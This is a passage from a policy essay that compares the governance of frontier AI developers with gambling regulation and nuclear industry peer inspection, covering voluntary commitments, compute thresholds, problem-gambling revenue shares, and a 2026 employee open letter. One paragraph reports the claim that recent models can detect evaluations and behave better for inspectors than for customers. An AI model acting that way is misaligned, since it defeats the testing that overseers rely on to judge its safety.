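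Under a licence like Crown's, penalties depend on whether the operator keeps its promises. Export controls, by contrast, govern who may receive a technology, so officials can use them without asking whether a developer has followed its own safety policy.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI, including court oversight of sentencing software and the regulation of medical devices. Rost rates the design of developers' voluntary commitments as the weakest of the six, but calls them the mechanism that operates in practice for the most capable systems. These are one analyst's ratings, and Rost accepts that the commitments may be weak simply because the companies designed them that way.

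Rost also writes that recent models can detect an evaluation and adjust their behaviour, a problem gambling inspectors never had. Test purchases worked in British betting shops because staff didn't know which customer was the tester, and a roulette terminal pays out the same way whoever is playing. An AI model may behave better for an inspector than for a customer, so developers could keep every promise to test their models and still learn less than they think.

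AI also changes faster than gambling machines do. Betting terminals took stakes of up to £100 for more than fifteen years, so even a very late rule still suited them. California and the EU decide which AI models to cover mainly by the computing power used in training. *Beyond Training* points out that a model can also become more capable by using more computing power when it answers, for example by attempting a question many times. In the paper's example, a capability that needs 10²⁶ training operations in one design might need only 10²⁴ in another, which is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's.

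Voluntary codes have an advantage here, because a company can revise one in an afternoon, but the same freedom let Anthropic drop its pause.

Gambling regulators faced foreign competition, as AI regulators would. Norway imposed loss limits even though its residents could use foreign websites, and the limits still restrained people when they played the state's games. A country that acted alone to limit its AI developers would gain less than Norway did, because the limits would do much less to protect its people from a dangerous model built elsewhere.

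### How much gambling revenue comes from harmed customers

The difference that most favours AI is the source of revenue. Several bodies have estimated how much gambling revenue comes from people who have gambling problems or are at risk of them. The Productivity Commission's *Gambling* (2010) did so for Australian gaming machines. A report for the Connecticut Department of Mental Health and Addiction Services (2024) covered all legal gambling in that state, and the University of Massachusetts Amherst tracked casino revenue in Massachusetts over ten years. *Gambling consumption and harm* (Kesaite, Wardle and Rossow, 2023) reviewed research from several countries, including a Finnish study.

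| Gambling covered | Group | Share of the money | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian gaming machines | Problem gamblers, about 15% of weekly players | About 40% of spending | Productivity Commission |
| All legal gambling in Connecticut | Problem gamblers, 1.8% of adults | 21.5% of revenue | Connecticut Department of Mental Health and Addiction Services |
| All legal gambling in Connecticut | At-risk gamblers, 4.9% of adults | 49.1% of revenue | Connecticut Department of Mental Health and Addiction Services |
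| Massachusetts casinos, 2021–22 | Problem and at-risk gamblers, about 10% of the population | 90% of revenue | UMass Amherst |
| British gambling | Problem and at-risk gamblers, 5% | 60% of profits | UK Parliament |
| Finnish gambling | Problem gamblers, 2.8% of gamblers | 18.8% of spending | Kesaite and colleagues |

The highest figures include people who are only at risk, many of whom may never come to harm. In Connecticut, problem gamblers alone account for about a fifth of revenue, and adding at-risk gamblers raises the share to about 71 per cent. The British figure may apply only to online gambling, because the chart of profits in the House of Lords report is limited to that.

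Most of these estimates rely on what people say they spend, which UMass Amherst warns tends to be unreliable when compared with known revenues. One study that Kesaite and colleagues reviewed used players' account records instead, and attributed more than 70 per cent of online casino revenue to people experiencing gambling problems. The reviewers caution that the studies measured concentration in different ways, so their results can't be compared precisely.

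The share of revenue that comes from problem gamblers varies widely by type of gambling. In Connecticut, they provided 12.4 per cent of lottery revenue but 51 per cent of sports betting revenue. *What proportion of gambling is problem gambling?* (Orford, Wardle and Griffiths, 2013) estimated that in Britain they might account for 20 to 30 per cent of spending on some forms, with moderate-risk gamblers adding another 10 to 20 per cent. Heavy spending and harm overlap only partly. In the Finnish study, the top 4.2 per cent of gamblers accounted for half of all spending, and 29 per cent of them were problem gamblers.

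Even the lower estimates are large enough to explain why casinos didn't interrupt people. The Productivity Commission concluded that effective measures on gaming machines would inevitably reduce the industry's revenue, because problem gamblers lose so much. In Connecticut, problem gamblers' share of revenue was roughly $400 million in 2022. A gambling company that sincerely promises to prevent harm is promising to give up some of its highest-spending customers for good.

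A catastrophe would earn AI developers nothing and could destroy them. They can keep a safety promise and still sell the same model to the same customers later. The delay can hurt them badly in a close race, but it is temporary.

AI developers still have less interest in safety than the public does. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, explains why in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025): a company cannot pay out more than it owns, so its losses are capped, while the public's are not. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion could remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident costing $5 trillion. The precaution would be worth $5 billion to society but at most $500 million to the developer's shareholders, who would lose money if it cost $1 billion. Developers have a much stronger motive than casinos to prevent the worst outcomes, but they would still be likely to spend too little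 on prevention.

### Whether asking for regulation shows sincerity

Several AI companies have asked for binding rules, which might suggest that they mean their promises. The British gambling industry also publicly supported reform. After the Lords report of 2020, Michael Dugher, chief executive of the Betting and Gaming Council, called himself a reformer willing to embrace "big changes". In *The Lords report into gambling was food for thought*, he urged the government to get on with its review of gambling law. The council also wanted "a race to the top on gambling standards", as long as regulation didn't unfairly restrict the majority who gambled safely. According to a UK Parliament transcript, the gambling executive Kenny Alexander told the Lords that he and his colleagues were "all fully committed" to reducing problem gambling.

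They may have meant it. But companies can want regulation for other reasons, such as respectability or the chance to influence a law they expect anyway. They can also support reform in general while paying consultants to examine the case for particular reforms. KPMG Econtech wrote *Economic Analysis on Productivity Commission Draft Report on Gambling* (2009) for the Australasian Gaming Council, an industry body. The council asked KPMG to examine, among other findings, the finding that a lasting 10 per cent cut in the costs of problem gambling would benefit society by about A$450 million a year.

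A request for regulation deserves more credit when the rule would hurt the company asking for it more than its rivals. IGGBA's request that government adopt IGGBA's own code therefore deserves little credit, and so does Anthropic's leaked draft bill. Dario Amodei's later proposal deserves more because it includes a compulsory wait between models. The harder test will come if Congress makes such a proposal stricter than its author wanted. Until then, AI companies' requests for rules deserve only a little more credit than Dugher's.

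### What the July 2026 letter shows about staff

Employees' fears are harder to dismiss as lobbying. On 28 July 2026, staff at the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. It did not call for an immediate slowdown. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and argues that this omission let people sign without agreeing on how great the danger was or when to act.

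A copy of the signatory list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 signatories on the first day, 267 of them anonymous. Willison (2026) reports 1,324 by early August. They included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. Mowshowitz quotes a count from the first evening that used LinkedIn's figures for total staff. About 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google and its DeepMind division.

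The gambling cases contain nothing comparable to the influence AI researchers may have over their employers. These researchers are much harder to replace than gaming-room attendants, so their employers have more reason to listen to them. At least some of the researchers are plainly frightened. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was in a "deadly race" and that nobody was willing to stop alone.

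But the signatories asked the government to act and asked nothing of their own employers, so the companies could endorse the letter without committing to anything. Some critics also thought it too mild. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity, said it was "softpedaling" the danger.

There is little evidence that staff pressure changes what companies do when money is at stake. Earlier in 2026, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter urging their companies to resist military pressure to loosen restrictions on AI. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that both companies were said to be negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. Less than three months after "Pacing the Frontier", OpenAI fired three of its safety researchers, though it denied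 firing them over their safety concerns.

Incidents seem to have had a more direct effect. Sam Altman said the July break-in forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, according to Axios. He called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". Fear of the product appears to influence AI leaders in a way that fear of problem gambling rarely influenced casino executives, though in this case only after an accident.

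### What nuclear operators had that gambling lacked

Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, whereas Victoria alone had more than 500 gaming machine operators. A smaller industry should be easier to monitor, but only if someone examines it closely. Crown broke its code for about twelve years, even though it was a single casino with its own regular reviews. American nuclear operators, by contrast, arranged to examine one another closely.

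Trout writes that after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, operators realised they were "hostages of each other", because one company's carelessness could turn the public against them all. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and grades plants, recommends improvements and spreads good practice. It relies mostly on peer pressure.

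Two other bodies strengthen that pressure. The operators' jointly owned insurer covers only members of the institute and uses the institute's inspections to set premiums, so a bad grade can raise an operator's premiums. The government regulator can revoke a plant's licence. The institute once got an operator's two top executives removed by passing damning information to the regulator. Trout cites researchers who argue that the system also needs a constant threat of stricter regulation.

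Parts of this existed in gambling. Victoria had licences, and British bookmakers had the Senet Group to oversee social responsibility. But none of the gambling cases had expert inspectors from within the industry whose findings affected what a company paid. Gambling companies also had less reason to police one another. After Crown was disgraced, Victoria imposed compulsory limits on the casino but not on pubs and clubs.

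AI developers' fates are probably more closely linked. Trout argues that one developer's disaster could ruin the whole industry's reputation, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear power. The aftermath of the Hugging Face break-in is mixed evidence for this. California sued only OpenAI, but the Federal Trade Commission sent demands to both OpenAI and Anthropic.

Sharing the consequences of an accident may not be enough to make companies organise. Since 1975, American law has required every nuclear operator to contribute when a major accident anywhere costs more than the first layer of insurance covers. This gave each operator a financial reason to care how the others ran their plants, but they set up the institute only after Three Mile Island. Trout thinks AI developers could organise sooner, and favours a government insurance requirement that would push them to form a mutual insurer. Trout's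 employer would have an interest in a market for AI insurance, although it did not fund the research.

Trout thinks the Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' own safety body, has "a very long way to go" before it resembles the nuclear institute. Its members share information about threats but don't inspect one another. Competition is a serious obstacle to such inspections, because a rival's engineers would learn the methods that Anthropic removed from METR's report. Competition law could also make it risky for companies to agree on when to slow down.

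An independent inspector avoids the first problem. During its eleven weeks at Anthropic, METR already had some of the access that nuclear inspectors have, but no insurance premium or licence depended on what it found.
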